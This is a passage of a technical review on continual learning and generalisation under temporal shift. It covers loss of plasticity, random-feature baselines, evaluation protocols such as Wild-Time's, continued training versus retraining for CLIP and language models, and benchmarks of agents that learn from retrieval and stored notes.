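The strongest existing method was SLCA, which slowly updates the whole network and stores statistics of each class's features. The version that stores variances scored 82.8% in familiar styles and 47.6% in others. Yan and colleagues' addition, DoT, combines class information from the network's last layer with style information from its middle layers to imitate each class in each style. Retraining the output layer on these imitations raised the scores to 87.3% and 54.2%. With household objects in place of digits, the gain in other styles was only about two points. In a variant where no task had used the test style, DoT raised SLCA's accuracy from 42.3% to 56.7%, though both figures had standard deviations above 12 points over three runs.

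### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, even from correct labels. This loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, which is a decline in performance on old data.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated this loss with thousands of small tasks. In each task, the network trained on 1,200 ImageNet photos to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses, before moving on to another pair. The tasks were equally difficult on average, so falling accuracy meant that the network was learning less well. Accuracy on new test images reached 88% in the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it had fallen to about the level of a linear classifier or below, whatever the learning rate.

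A second experiment was closer to the practice of organisations that retrain on all their data. The network learned 100 classes of small photos, five more in each round, and kept training on all the old ones. At first, its earlier training helped it do better than a network retrained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it fell behind, and by the end of the 20 rounds its accuracy was 5% lower. With monthly updates, 20 rounds would take less than two years.

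Dohare and colleagues found that in networks that lost plasticity, the weights grew, the units became more alike, and more units became inactive, up to a quarter of them in one test. An inactive unit outputs zero for every input, so it receives no gradient and stops learning. Some standard techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the loss of plasticity worse.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing the least useful units. It updates a unit's utility u at each step as

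u ← 0.99u + 0.01 |h| Σ_k |w_k|,

where h is the unit's output and the w_k are its outgoing weights. From time to time the method gives the unit with the lowest utility new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement does not disturb existing predictions, and protects the new unit until it has had time to become useful. In the 100-class experiment, this meant replacing about one unit in the 512-unit last layer every 200 updates, which was enough to remove the loss entirely. Simpler measures that keep weights small also helped in many of the tests.

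Later work disputes how much the effect depends on abrupt change. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) gave the same handwritten digits new random labels in each task. Accuracy on the training data fell from 100% to the level of guessing within 50 tasks. In their comparison of step sizes, accuracy stayed nearly perfect when they moved from each set of labels to the next in 50 small steps. They argue that small changes let the network follow a good solution as that solution shifts, while a sudden change leaves the network stuck in a bad one.

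Slow change did not prevent the loss in one of Dohare and colleagues' tests. Errors rose even though only one input bit flipped at a time, but the network had only five hidden units, too few to represent the correct answer. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*. They trained language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, repeating the cycle many times. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not among the eight. The two smallest models learned more slowly after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters slowed only after the seventh. Models of every size eventually declined. Larger models declined later, but the delay grew less than in proportion to their size. They also found a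 loss when the mixture of languages never changed, so long training alone can cause the problem, although gradual change may delay it.

### Fixed random features

Continual-learning methods usually assume that the features a network learns from a stream are worth having. *RanDumb* (Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) challenged this assumption with a method that learns no features. It passes the raw pixels through thousands of sine and cosine functions chosen at random before any data arrive. It keeps a running average of the outputs for each class, along with one covariance matrix. To classify a new image, it rescales by that matrix and picks the class with the nearest average. It sees each example once and stores none. Averages do not depend on the order of the data, so the final classifier is the same for any ordering of the stream, and a new class cannot overwrite an old one's average.

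The table gives accuracies when classes arrive one at a time. PEC was the strongest competing method overall. VAE-GC learns its features from the stream, and joint training makes one pass over all the classes mixed together.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-GC | 84.0% | 42.7% | 19.7% | 12.1% |
| PEC | 92.3% | 58.9% | 26.5% | 14.9% |
| RanDumb | 98.3% | 55.6% | 28.6% | 17.7% |
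| Joint training | 98.3% | 74.2% | 33.0% | 25.3% |

On CIFAR-10, RanDumb lost to PEC and, in a separate test, to GDumb, which trains only on 1,000 stored examples and reached 61.2% accuracy. But RanDumb's random features beat VAE-GC's learned features on every dataset.

Prabhu and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may be too restrictive for good features to emerge, and the joint-training row supports this. Joint training involves no forgetting, yet one pass over CIFAR-100 reached only 33.0% accuracy. Dohare and colleagues' network, which kept all its data and made thousands of passes, reached 76.1% on the same 100 classes. The sceptical result is therefore strongest for streams that allow one pass and little or no storage.

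This result partly extends to pretrained networks. When a frozen pretrained network replaced the random functions, the same classifier matched SLCA's 86.8% on CIFAR-100 and scored 67.1% on photos of car models, compared with SLCA's 18.2%. However, these tests add new classes and don't measure whether the model can recognise old classes in a new domain.

Yan and colleagues did ask this. They did not test RanDumb, but they tested a similar method, RanPAC, which also relies on pretrained features, a fixed random projection and a shared covariance matrix. On their digits, RanPAC scored 89.3% in familiar styles but only 1.4% in others, where SLCA, which keeps updating its features, scored 47.6%. The gap between the two methods was much smaller on household objects, with RanPAC at 70.9% and SLCA at 73.3%, perhaps because the pretrained features already handled most of the differences in style.

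## Do methods built for one setting work in the other?

A learner that has all its source domains at once can still train on them as if they arrived one by one, and this has brought small gains. A one-shot method such as CORAL can also run on a stream if someone first divides the stream into domains, but this has mostly failed to beat ERM.

### Simulated sequences for a one-shot test

MLDG, the meta-learning method that rehearses the final test during training, sets aside one source domain at random at each step and lowers

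ℒ₁(θ) + β ℒ₂(θ − α∇ℒ₁(θ)),

where ℒ₁ is the loss on the remaining source domains pooled together, ℒ₂ is the loss on the domain set aside, α is a step size and β is a weight. The second term is the loss on the held-out domain after one gradient step on the others. It is low when a step that helps the other domains also helps the one set aside.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization*, extended this to whole sequences. Their method shuffles the N source domains and adds up the losses along the way:

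ℒ₁(θ) + β Σ_{i=2}^{N} ℒᵢ(θ − α∇Σ_{j<i} ℒⱼ(θ)),

where ℒᵢ is now the loss on the i-th domain in the shuffled order. The first domain prepares the model for the second, the first two prepare it for the third, and so on. Training draws a new order at every step, so that it covers all possible orders. With three source domains there are six orders, against three choices of held-out domain in MLDG. With four there are 24, against four.

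A Taylor expansion shows what the objective rewards. For a small α,

ℒ₂(θ − α∇ℒ₁) ≈ ℒ₂(θ) − α ∇ℒ₁·∇ℒ₂,

so with three source domains the whole objective is approximately

ℒ₁ + βℒ₂ + βℒ₃ − αβ (∇ℒ₁·∇ℒ₂ + ∇ℒ₁·∇ℒ₃ + ∇ℒ₂·∇ℒ₃).

The first three terms amount to pooled training. Each dot product is positive when the same small change to the parameters would lower the loss on both domains, and because the dot products are subtracted, this agreement lowers the objective. On PACS, relying more on fur texture might lower the loss on photos but raise it on sketches, which gives a negative product. Relying more on the animal's outline might lower both losses, which gives a positive one.

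A single MLDG step compares the held-out domain with the other domains pooled together, so it doesn't account for disagreement among them. But over many steps MLDG covers every pair, so sequences have less of an advantage than the count for three domains suggests (six orders against three choices of held-out domain). With β = 1, the approximate objective is the same for every order. The sequences are a training device, and a learner that averages over all orders can't learn a trend from the domains' true order.

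The exact gradient of this objective contains second derivatives, which are expensive. Li and colleagues leave these out by default, and also offer a much simpler version:

1. Copy the current parameters θ to θ̃.
2. Go through the source domains in random order, taking one gradient step on θ̃ for each.
3. Move θ part of the way towards θ̃, then start again with a new order.

They show that these steps also increase the dot products on average. On PACS, the simple version trained in 11.0 minutes, the same as pooled training, while MLDG took 49.8 minutes and the standard sequential version took 72.6. Steps 1 and 2 are ordinary fine-tuning on one domain after another. This causes catastrophic forgetting in a real stream, but here every domain comes back on the next pass.

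The table gives average accuracies when each domain in turn is the unseen target. VLCS combines four photo collections, and IXMAS shows human actions filmed by five cameras.

| Training | VLCS | IXMAS | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 71.2% | 92.2% | 79.1% |
| MLDG | 72.3% | 91.9% | 80.7% |
| Sequential, simple version | 72.8% | 92.7% | 81.4% |
| Sequential | 73.5% | 92.8% | 81.5% |

The sequential version has the best average on all three benchmarks, but it leads pooled training by only 0.6 to 2.4 points. ERM's score on PACS varies by about two points from paper to paper. On one of the VLCS collections, the sequential version scored 64.0%, below the 65.8% for pooled training.

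Li and colleagues still tested the method on the standard one-shot problem, with a fixed set of source and target domains, so their results don't show how it would do on a real stream. The nearest evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues' tests on rotated digits, where plain MLDG beat ERM but trailed DDA, which used the order of the domains.

### One-shot methods on ageing data

The main test in the opposite direction is *Wild-Time* (2022), which compared 13 methods on six tasks: predicting gender from yearbook photos, land use from satellite images, readmission and death from hospital records, topics from news headlines, and subject categories from the titles of academic papers. The methods were ERM, five from the one-shot literature, four from continual learning, two that first learn features without labels, and SWA, which averages a network's weights over the course of training.

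CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO require a domain label for each example, and a stream has no such labels. *Wild-Time* created them by sliding a window along the timeline and treating each window as a domain. With 12 months of data and a three-month window, the first domain is January to March, the second February to April, and the tenth October to December. In general, T periods and a window of length L give T − L + 1 domains. Neighbouring domains overlap heavily, and the methods ignore their order, so most of the information in the dates is lost.

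The table compares ERM's scores on data from its training period with the scores of ERM and six other methods on later data. All scores are accuracies except those for hospital deaths, which are AUC × 100.

| Method and test data | Yearbook | Satellite | Readmission | Deaths | Headlines | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, training period | 98.0 | 58.1 | 73.0 | 90.9 | 79.4 | 53.8 |
| ERM, later | 79.5 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 45.9 |
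| CORAL, later | 77.5 | 49.4 | 57.3 | 78.0 | 70.1 | 42.3 |
| IRM, later | 80.5 | 45.0 | 56.5 | 76.2 | 70.2 | 35.8 |
| GroupDRO, later | 77.1 | 43.9 | 56.1 | 76.9 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| LISA, later | 83.7 | 52.3 | 56.9 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| SWA, later | 84.3 | 54.1 | 59.1 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 44.4 |
| Fine-tuning in order, later | 82.0 | 44.3 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 50.3 |

No family beat ERM consistently. The three methods that used the windows all beat it at predicting hospital deaths, but ERM's score there had a standard deviation of nine points over three runs. On satellite images and papers, they scored 3.6 to 10.2 points below ERM. LISA, which blends examples that share a label, regardless of domain, did better than those three on yearbook photos, satellite images and papers.

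Fine-tuning on the domains in time order scored 4.4 points above ERM on paper classification but 9.8 points below it on satellite images. *Wild-Time* describes incremental training as weaker than invariant learning on every task except yearbook photos, but in its results all four continual-learning methods beat all five one-shot methods on hospital readmission and paper classification.

The amount of data per year may explain much of this contrast. Every year of papers has more than 50,000 training titles, while eight of the 11 satellite training years have fewer than 6,500 images each. If so, recent data alone are enough for papers, but a classifier of satellite images needs the older years to keep its statistical error down. Consistent with this explanation, when *Wild-Time* cut the training data to a third, fine-tuning's lead on papers shrank to 2.8 points and its deficit on satellite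 images grew to 11.3 points. The choice of network mattered less, since fine-tuning won on papers and lost on satellite images with each of three networks.

ERM's fall from 98.0% to 79.5% shows how much a model's accuracy can drop over time, but it is not an estimate of the usual drop. *Wild-Time* included only datasets that showed such a decline, and left out one on rainfall because its drop was not clear. It then tried several dates for dividing past from future and kept the one with the largest gap between the two.

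### How the score decides the winner

All the figures in that table come from a single division into past and future. To compare this with repeated scoring, let R_{i,j} be the accuracy in period j of a model whose training ended in period i. Eval-Fix uses one row of this matrix. With a split after period s and T periods in all, the average score is

Avg_fix = 1/(T − s) · Σ_{j=s+1}^{T} R_{s,j},

and the worst-period score is the lowest accuracy in the same row. Eval-Stream uses many rows but looks only K periods ahead in each. If 𝒯 is the set of training dates, then

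Avg_stream = 1/(|𝒯|K) · Σ_{t∈𝒯} Σ_{j=t+1}^{t+K} R_{t,j},

and the worst-period score takes the lowest of the K accuracies in each row and averages these over the rows.

Suppose a road authority is choosing between fine-tuning its roadside classifier on each new period's images and retraining it on all past images pooled. In each cell, the first number is the fine-tuned classifier's accuracy and the second is the retrained one's.

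| Training ends in | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 90 / 86 | 78 / 80 | 66 / 74 | 55 / 70 |
| Period 2 | – | 92 / 86 | 80 / 82 | 62 / 78 |
| Period 3 | – | – | 91 / 85 | 81 / 81 |

Eval-Fix with a split after period 2 averages the middle row, which gives 78.0 for fine-tuning and 82.0 for pooling. Eval-Stream with K = 2 averages the first two available cells in each row, which gives 85.3 for fine-tuning and 83.3 for pooling. The ranking changes even though both averages come from the same table of accuracies, because fine-tuning is better one period ahead but deteriorates faster, and Eval-Fix gives more weight to distant periods.

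The worst-period score reverses the ranking again. Under Eval-Stream, pooling scores 81.0 and fine-tuning 79.7, because fine-tuning's weaker second period now determines its score in every row.

Late labels have a similar effect. *Wild-Time* lets a model train on all of a period's labels before the next period begins. If the road authority's labels arrived one period later, the classifier in use during period 4 would have learned only from periods 1 and 2. The relevant accuracies would then be those two steps ahead, where pooling scores 81.0 and fine-tuning 79.7. If the labels are prompt and the authority updates every period, the relevant accuracies are those one step ahead, where fine-tuning scores 91.0 and pooling 85.7. The right K therefore depends on how often the operator retrains and how late the labels are. *Wild-Time* set it at three years for headlines, six for papers and satellite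 images, and ten for yearbook photos.

A method's hyperparameters also have to be chosen using past data. *Wild-Time* tuned each method on a random tenth of the examples from every training period, which favours hyperparameters that work well across the past as a whole. Madaan and colleagues instead tune on the most recent data. At time t, they go back to the models available one step earlier, find the hyperparameters that would have worked best on data from t, and use them for the future. A one-shot learner can't do this because it has no earlier targets to test on.

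However, holding out the newest data for validation can produce a worse model. On tables of numerical and categorical data, *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) found that splitting training and validation data by time generally gave worse models than splitting them at random. It examined two possible causes: the model no longer trains on the most recent examples, and the validation set may be biased. An improved time-based split performed about as well as the random split and was more stable.

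### Reruns from 2025 and 2026

Madaan and colleagues scored several of the same methods on the next K periods of four *Wild-Time* datasets. They retrained their ERM model on all the data up to each date.

| Method | Yearbook | Satellite | Headlines | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on all past data | 92.1% | 32.8% | 69.4% | 42.8% |
| CORAL | 88.6% | 31.8% | 68.7% | 41.7% |
| IRM | 90.2% | 30.5% | 68.3% | 39.4% |
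| GroupDRO | 86.4% | 30.8% | 67.6% | 40.6% |
| Latest fine-tuned model | 92.6% | 32.3% | 70.6% | 47.3% |

The three one-shot methods trailed ERM on every dataset. The latest model beat ERM on three datasets and nearly tied with it on satellite images, where fine-tuning had lost by almost ten points under the fixed split. The protocol is probably not the only reason the gap narrowed. Repeated scoring includes early years, when every method had few satellite images to learn from, and all the accuracies are much lower.

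In *Tracking Adaptation Time*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) reran the satellite task as a stream. Fine-tuning scored 27.1%, compared with 25.7% for ERM and 24.8% for CORAL. But they trained ERM separately on each year's images, so their comparison measures the benefit of carrying a network over from one year to the next. It doesn't show whether fine-tuning beats pooling images across years.

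With a fixed split, Liu, Miller and colleagues found that invariant learning clearly succeeded only on yearbook photos, where IRM averaged 94.5% over future domains and ERM averaged 88.5%. IRM trailed ERM by 4.8 points on satellite images, 6.4 on CLEAR-100 and 7.1 on rotated digits. CORAL also beat ERM on one dataset and trailed it on several. In Madaan and colleagues' stream, IRM trailed ERM on yearbook photos too, so even that success depends on how the test is set up.

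Of the one-shot methods, DiWA transferred best in these tests. It averages the weights of several models, which makes the result depend less on random variation in any one training run. DiWA beat ERM by 6.9 points on yearbook photos, 1.5 on CLEAR-100 and 1.0 on satellite images, and scored within 0.1 points of ERM on headlines, rotated digits and CLEAR-10. Unlike IRM, it doesn't require a feature to keep its meaning over the decades, which may be why it rarely hurts performance.

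Results for incremental training still conflict. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* tested it on the academic papers with DistilBERT, the small language model that *Wild-Time* had used. ERM scored 45.9% in both studies, but incremental training scored 43.1% in the newer one and 50.3% in *Wild-Time*. The newer study trained only small add-on matrices and froze the original network, which may explain the difference. With a language model of eight billion parameters, incremental training beat ERM by 1.7 points. The paper's own method, which forecasts parameters, scored best in nine of ten real-data settings, all except this one.

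The two approaches can also be combined, with a one-shot method supplying the features and the order of the data determining how to use them. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) took the features of the yearbook networks already trained for *Wild-Time* and fitted a new final layer to them, weighting the past data to suit the future. The paper concludes that the shift that remains after other methods have dealt with the main effects is still worth correcting.

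### Outdated models and harder data

When accuracy falls over time, the model may be out of date or the new data may simply be harder to classify. Iovine and colleagues separate the two by comparing an old model with one trained on the target period itself. If A(t, τ) is the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t, their temporal adaptation score over the next n periods is

TAS_t = Σ_{k=1}^{n} A(t, t+k) / Σ_{k=1}^{n} A(t+k, t+k).

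On yearbook photos from around 1970, one method's accuracy fell from about 99% in the training period to 77% in later periods, but its score was about 90%. Up-to-date models must therefore have averaged about 86%, since 77 is about 90% of 86. By this measure, about 13 points of the 22-point fall came from harder photos and the other nine from the model being out of date.

*Wild-Time* had looked for the same effect by adding later data to the training set. This raised accuracy on the later yearbook photos to 94.6%, which suggests that most of them are not especially hard. Accuracy in the worst year was still only 78.6%, so the photos from some years may be hard. On headlines, the added data closed most of the gap. On hospital readmissions, it lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 57.2%, so there is no evidence that the original drop on later readmissions data came from an outdated model.

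A ratio can also rank a less accurate method higher. On satellite images, SI, a continual-learning method, had a higher adaptation score than fine-tuning (80.1% against 75.9%) but was slightly less accurate on future data. Its up-to-date models were weaker, which made its old ones look better in the ratio. Iovine and colleagues also report a stability horizon, the number of years for which an old model keeps a chosen share of an up-to-date model's accuracy. At 60%, the horizon was 5.1 years for fine-tuning and 4.9 for CORAL. A road authority would probably want a much higher share, which would shorten the horizon.

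The same caution applies to measuring how much accuracy a model loses. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained a range of networks on all data up to each date and tested them on every period. On yearbook photos, their best convolutional networks scored about 92.8% in the training period and dropped nearly 14 points on later years. A small network with no image structure built into its design dropped only 7.1 points. They conclude that accuracy in the training period does not predict robustness, and that the features which separate the classes best are often the first to go out of date. But the convolutional networks averaged 79.0% on later years and the small network 62.3%, so choosing the network with the smallest drop would have meant almost 17 points lower accuracy. The ranking changed only at the longest gaps, where every network was close to chance accuracy.

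All these benchmarks test on data that already exist, so researchers can tune their methods to them, even unintentionally, and pretrained models may have seen them. *Impermanent* (Garza and Rosillo, 2026) avoids both problems by scoring forecasts that models make before the test data exist. It tracks activity in the 400 most-starred software repositories, including new issues and code changes, and updates its test window daily. It covers only time-series forecasting, so comparisons between one-shot and stream methods for image and text classifiers still rely on archived data.

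## Does the difference still matter for large pretrained models?

Large pretrained models change both problems. A model trained on much of the public web may already have seen a benchmark's supposedly new style, so a one-shot test may no longer measure generalisation to an unseen domain. But its training data stop at a knowledge cutoff date and cannot include what came after it.

### Sketches in the training data

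In 2020, researchers working on PACS used networks pretrained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photos. CLIP learned from captioned web images of every kind, and it recognises sketches and paintings far better. Either it has learned what a dog looks like in any style, or its training data contained many drawings of dogs.

To find out which, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed the drawings and retrained CLIP (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They started with about 200 million web images and labelled 19,000 of them by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They based the labels mainly on texture, which photos preserve and sketches, paintings and clip art simplify. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest, with thresholds strict enough that about 98% of the accepted images were classified correctly. This produced 57 million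 natural images and 16 million renditions. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the web images, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two kinds of image. The table gives the accuracy of the same CLIP design trained from scratch on 57 million images of different kinds.

| Training images | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
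| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On most rendition test sets, the model trained on natural images, without renditions, reached about 0.4 times the accuracy of one trained on random web images, while its accuracy on natural images held up. This ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images.

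An earlier study led by Mayilvahanan was more favourable to CLIP, but it removed only training images that closely resembled the test images. At least 6.4% of the remaining training data were renditions, so a model that had never seen a particular sketch of a guitar may still have seen thousands of other sketches.

The model trained on natural images still did far better than chance, so some of its ability carries over to new styles. The experiment covers only one kind of shift, and CLIP models in practical use were trained on many more images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for these larger models because the ratio was so stable.

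Someone who only wants to sort sketches need not care whether CLIP generalises to them or was trained on sketches. The difference does matter for domains that are missing from the web, such as images from a hospital's new scanner. It also matters for benchmarks, since a high PACS score from a web-trained backbone is weak evidence of how well it will do on unseen domains.

### What a cutoff date leaves out

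*TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 12.7 billion image-caption pairs from 2014 to 2022, each dated by when it first appeared in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In one test, a model must match images from a given year with their captions.

OpenAI's original CLIP models, whose data ended in 2020, were about 8% less accurate on image-caption pairs from 2021 and 2022 than models trained on newer data. The gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19. The older models lost only about 1% on average in classifying objects, but about 4% on motor vehicles. They showed no comparable drop on photos from Flickr. Standard robustness tests did not reveal the problem, and even made the older models look slightly more robust.

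A language model's cutoff is also less sharp than a single date suggests, because a new web crawl contains many old pages. *TiC-LM*, a language-model benchmark described below, found that a model's knowledge of Wikipedia's contents from a given month often peaked years after it had trained on that month's crawl. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives an example of the resulting confusion. A model asked which year the Tokyo Olympics were scheduled for as of 2019 may answer 2021, the postponed date, instead of 2020.

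### Continued training compared with retraining

The obvious remedy is to retrain the model from scratch whenever new data arrive, but this takes a lot of compute. Garg and colleagues set a compute budget C for each yearly update. Continuing from the previous year's model uses C a year, or 7C over the benchmark's seven steps. Retraining on all the data so far uses tC at step t, for a total of (1 + 2 + … + 7)C = 28C. The fourfold saving therefore follows from how the comparison is set up, and the experiment measures how much accuracy is lost in exchange.

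The table gives results for the second-largest version of the benchmark. The ImageNet column is for the final model. The other columns give average accuracy at finding the right match for data from before, during and after each model's latest training year.

| Method | Compute | ImageNet | Earlier years | Same year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued on new data only | 7C | 44.7% | 52.6% | 58.4% | 41.1% |
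| Continued with replay of all old data | 7C | 48.9% | 62.1% | 57.3% | 41.2% |
| The same, with extra compute | about 10.6C | 53.0% | 63.0% | 57.8% | 41.2% |
| Retrained from scratch | 28C | 53.6% | 64.3% | 58.6% | 41.8% |

Replay raised accuracy by 9.5 points on earlier years and lowered it by 1.1 points on the same year. With extra compute, continued training came within 1.3 points of retraining on every measure and still used about 2.7 times less compute. None of the methods improved accuracy much on later years, where even the retrained models were almost 17 points less accurate than on the same year. Some years may be harder than others, but regular updating seems to keep a model current without preparing it for data from later years.

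Data selection can also leave a model less suited to newer data. Developers often use an existing CLIP model to choose images that match their captions well, and Garg and colleagues found preliminary evidence that this favours older data. At the largest scale, models trained on data selected this way did 6% better on fixed benchmarks but over 5% worse on the dated matching task.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, ran a similar comparison for language, with 114 monthly crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. They first trained a model with three billion parameters on 110 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the first month. They then trained it on more tokens, split equally among the other 113 months, bringing the total to 440 billion. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, one about every two years, using 1.16 trillion tokens in total and 2.6 times as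 much compute.

The best method for general web text took half of each month's tokens from the new crawl and half from all the older ones, and gradually lowered the peak learning rate. It almost exactly matched the retrained series on earlier months and beat it on current ones, partly because a model retrained every two years is often more than a year old when it is tested on new text. The continually trained models still performed worse than a model freshly retrained on the same number of tokens.

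### Subjects that need old data and subjects that do not

The right amount of replay depends on the subject. The next table compares models on text from about the same time as their latest training data. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and each score is the logarithm of the ratio between a model's perplexity and that of a baseline trained from scratch on data up to July 2024. Lower is better, and a score of 0.1 means a perplexity about 10% higher than the baseline's. The continued models in this table did not use the falling peak learning rate.

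| Text | New data only | Half old data | Equal share for every month | Retrained every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| Stack Overflow (programming answers) | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Mathematics answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
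| Changed Wikipedia facts | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.035 |

Replay hurt performance on PyTorch but improved it on NumPy, although both are programming libraries. PyTorch appeared in 2016, so replay uses part of the training on pages written before it existed. NumPy's origins go back to 1995, and the early crawls contain much of what a model can learn about it. Mathematics changes slowly, and crawls from before February 2016 were the most useful for it.

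Giving every month an equal share of the training tokens did badly on most fast-changing text because, by the end, only one token in 114 came from the newest month. Garg and colleagues had found that replaying all old data worked well, but they tested it over only seven steps.

Dropping old data also worsens performance on older material, which this table does not show. On general web pages from earlier months, the model trained only on new data scored 0.082, worse than the 0.007 with half replay. Performance on facts from Wikipedia fell much less, probably because later crawls repeat them. These differences are another form of the trade-off between statistical error and drift error, and no single window of training data is best for a model that covers every subject.

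### Forecasting a small update

Continued training always needs some data from the new period. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* introduced LoTiC, which instead tries to forecast the change the model will need. LoTiC builds on LoRA, a common technique that keeps a pretrained weight matrix W fixed and adds a small trained update, BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, B might be 4,096 × 8 and A 8 × 4,096, so the update would have 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W.

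Training a separate B and A for each year would produce a sequence that is hard to extend. For any invertible matrix M, the pair BM and M⁻¹A gives exactly the same update as B and A, so the factors can change a lot from year to year even if the model does not. LoTiC uses the same B and A for all dates and puts a small matrix between them:

ΔW(t) = B F_t A.

Only the core F_t depends on time. With the sizes above, it has 8 × 8 = 64 entries. In the main version, F_t = exp(tG), where G is a learned matrix and exp is the matrix exponential, so computing a future update requires only a future value of t. Other versions produce the core with a recurrent network or a small network that takes the date as its input.

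This makes forecasting practical for large models. For a language model with eight billion parameters, LoTiC added 6,144 parameters to the 4.7 million of an ordinary LoRA update. When the researchers applied FreKoo's forecasting method to LoRA updates, it needed 697 million trainable parameters for a model with 66 million parameters, and it ran out of memory on every model with 300 million or more.

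The test most favourable to LoTiC used two crescents of points that rotated 18 degrees with each domain, with 15 domains for training and the next five as targets. With the eight-billion-parameter model, LoTiC had an error of 0.9%, compared with 12.7% for the best competing method. The gains on real data were smaller. On yearbook photos, with the smaller of two image models, LoTiC had an error of 9.3%, compared with 11.7% for the best competing method. On news headlines, with the largest language model, the errors were 19.0% and 19.3%. In a test of continuing news articles, a score for overlap with the real text rose from 12.2 to 14.3.

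A matrix exponential can represent steady rotation exactly, which probably helps on the crescents. On yearbook photos, the error was 9.3% with the exponential core, 11.5% with the date network and 12.9% with the recurrent network, against 13.8% for a LoRA update that ignores time. An operator would have to choose a core before seeing the future data. A trend in the weights may capture changing fashions or vocabulary, but it cannot supply a new fact, such as who won an election.

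### Change without new weights

A system can also follow change by altering what its model reads. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes both routes with one formula:

(θ_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(θ_n, s_n, e_n).

Here θ is the model's weights, s is information stored outside them, e is new experience, and U is the rule that updates the system. Continued training changes θ, while an agent with frozen weights changes only s.

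There are three common ways to do this. Retrieval searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. A long context keeps the full record of earlier work in the input. With stored notes, the model generates notes on what it has learned, and the system adds them to later inputs. In each case the prediction is f(x, c_t), where f is fixed and c_t is the context at time t. Blanchard, Lee and Scott's 2011 predictor had the same form, with a new patient's unlabelled cells as the context.

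How much it helps to put information about a shift in the model's input depends on the kind of shift. Suppose the road authority replaces its classifier with a pretrained model that reads both images and text. If the authority redefines "snowy", one sentence in the input may be enough. A note of last week's label counts could help with label shift. The effect of a new lens is harder to describe in words. A few labelled images in the input might help, but if the model cannot recognise the road surface at all, it probably needs further training.

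Context also helps only if someone has recorded the change and the system finds the right version of that record. A frozen model with search can therefore still be out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) examines a case in which an outdated retrieved document overrides an answer the model would have got right.

### Agents on streams in 2026

In tests from 2026, leading models benefited from new information and past experience without any change to their weights, but they missed much of the possible benefit and kept conclusions they should have dropped.

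*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 to models whose knowledge ended earlier. The models could search articles published up to the simulated date, and they revised their forecasts on 330 questions day by day. GPT 5.5, the most accurate, finished with 24.8% of its leading answers correct. Without the new daily articles it reached 17.9%, so retrieval made up for part of the knowledge cutoff.

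GPT 5.5 did better still, at 31.2%, when it answered each question from scratch one day before the outcome, with access to the same news but no earlier forecasts to revise. Part of the gain may have come from handling one question at a time. A second experiment tested the effect of earlier forecasts more directly by starting every agent with the weakest agent's poor initial forecasts. After three months, none had reached zero, the score for making no forecasts. The same agents had finished above zero when they started with their own forecasts.

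Goel and colleagues tested three models without their stored notes, and all three did worse. But the notes sometimes led agents to treat their own earlier reasoning as fact and become overconfident. This resembles the way errors accumulate in test-time adaptation, except that the mistakes persist in a text file, which an operator can read and correct.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much agents gain from experience. They ran each system twice on the same sequence of problems, once with access to its past and once without. If the average rewards are r_with and r_without, and r_max is the highest possible, the normalised gain is

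(r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without).

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record in its context, gained 25.4% of the possible improvement. With a notepad instead of the full record, the same model gained 18.2%. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full record and 7.8% with a notepad. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything works better than dedicated memory systems, although in their results GPT-5.4 gained slightly more, 20.2%, with Mem0, a system that extracts and retrieves memories automatically. The sequences also had only tens of problems, and a full record becomes impractical once it outgrows the context.

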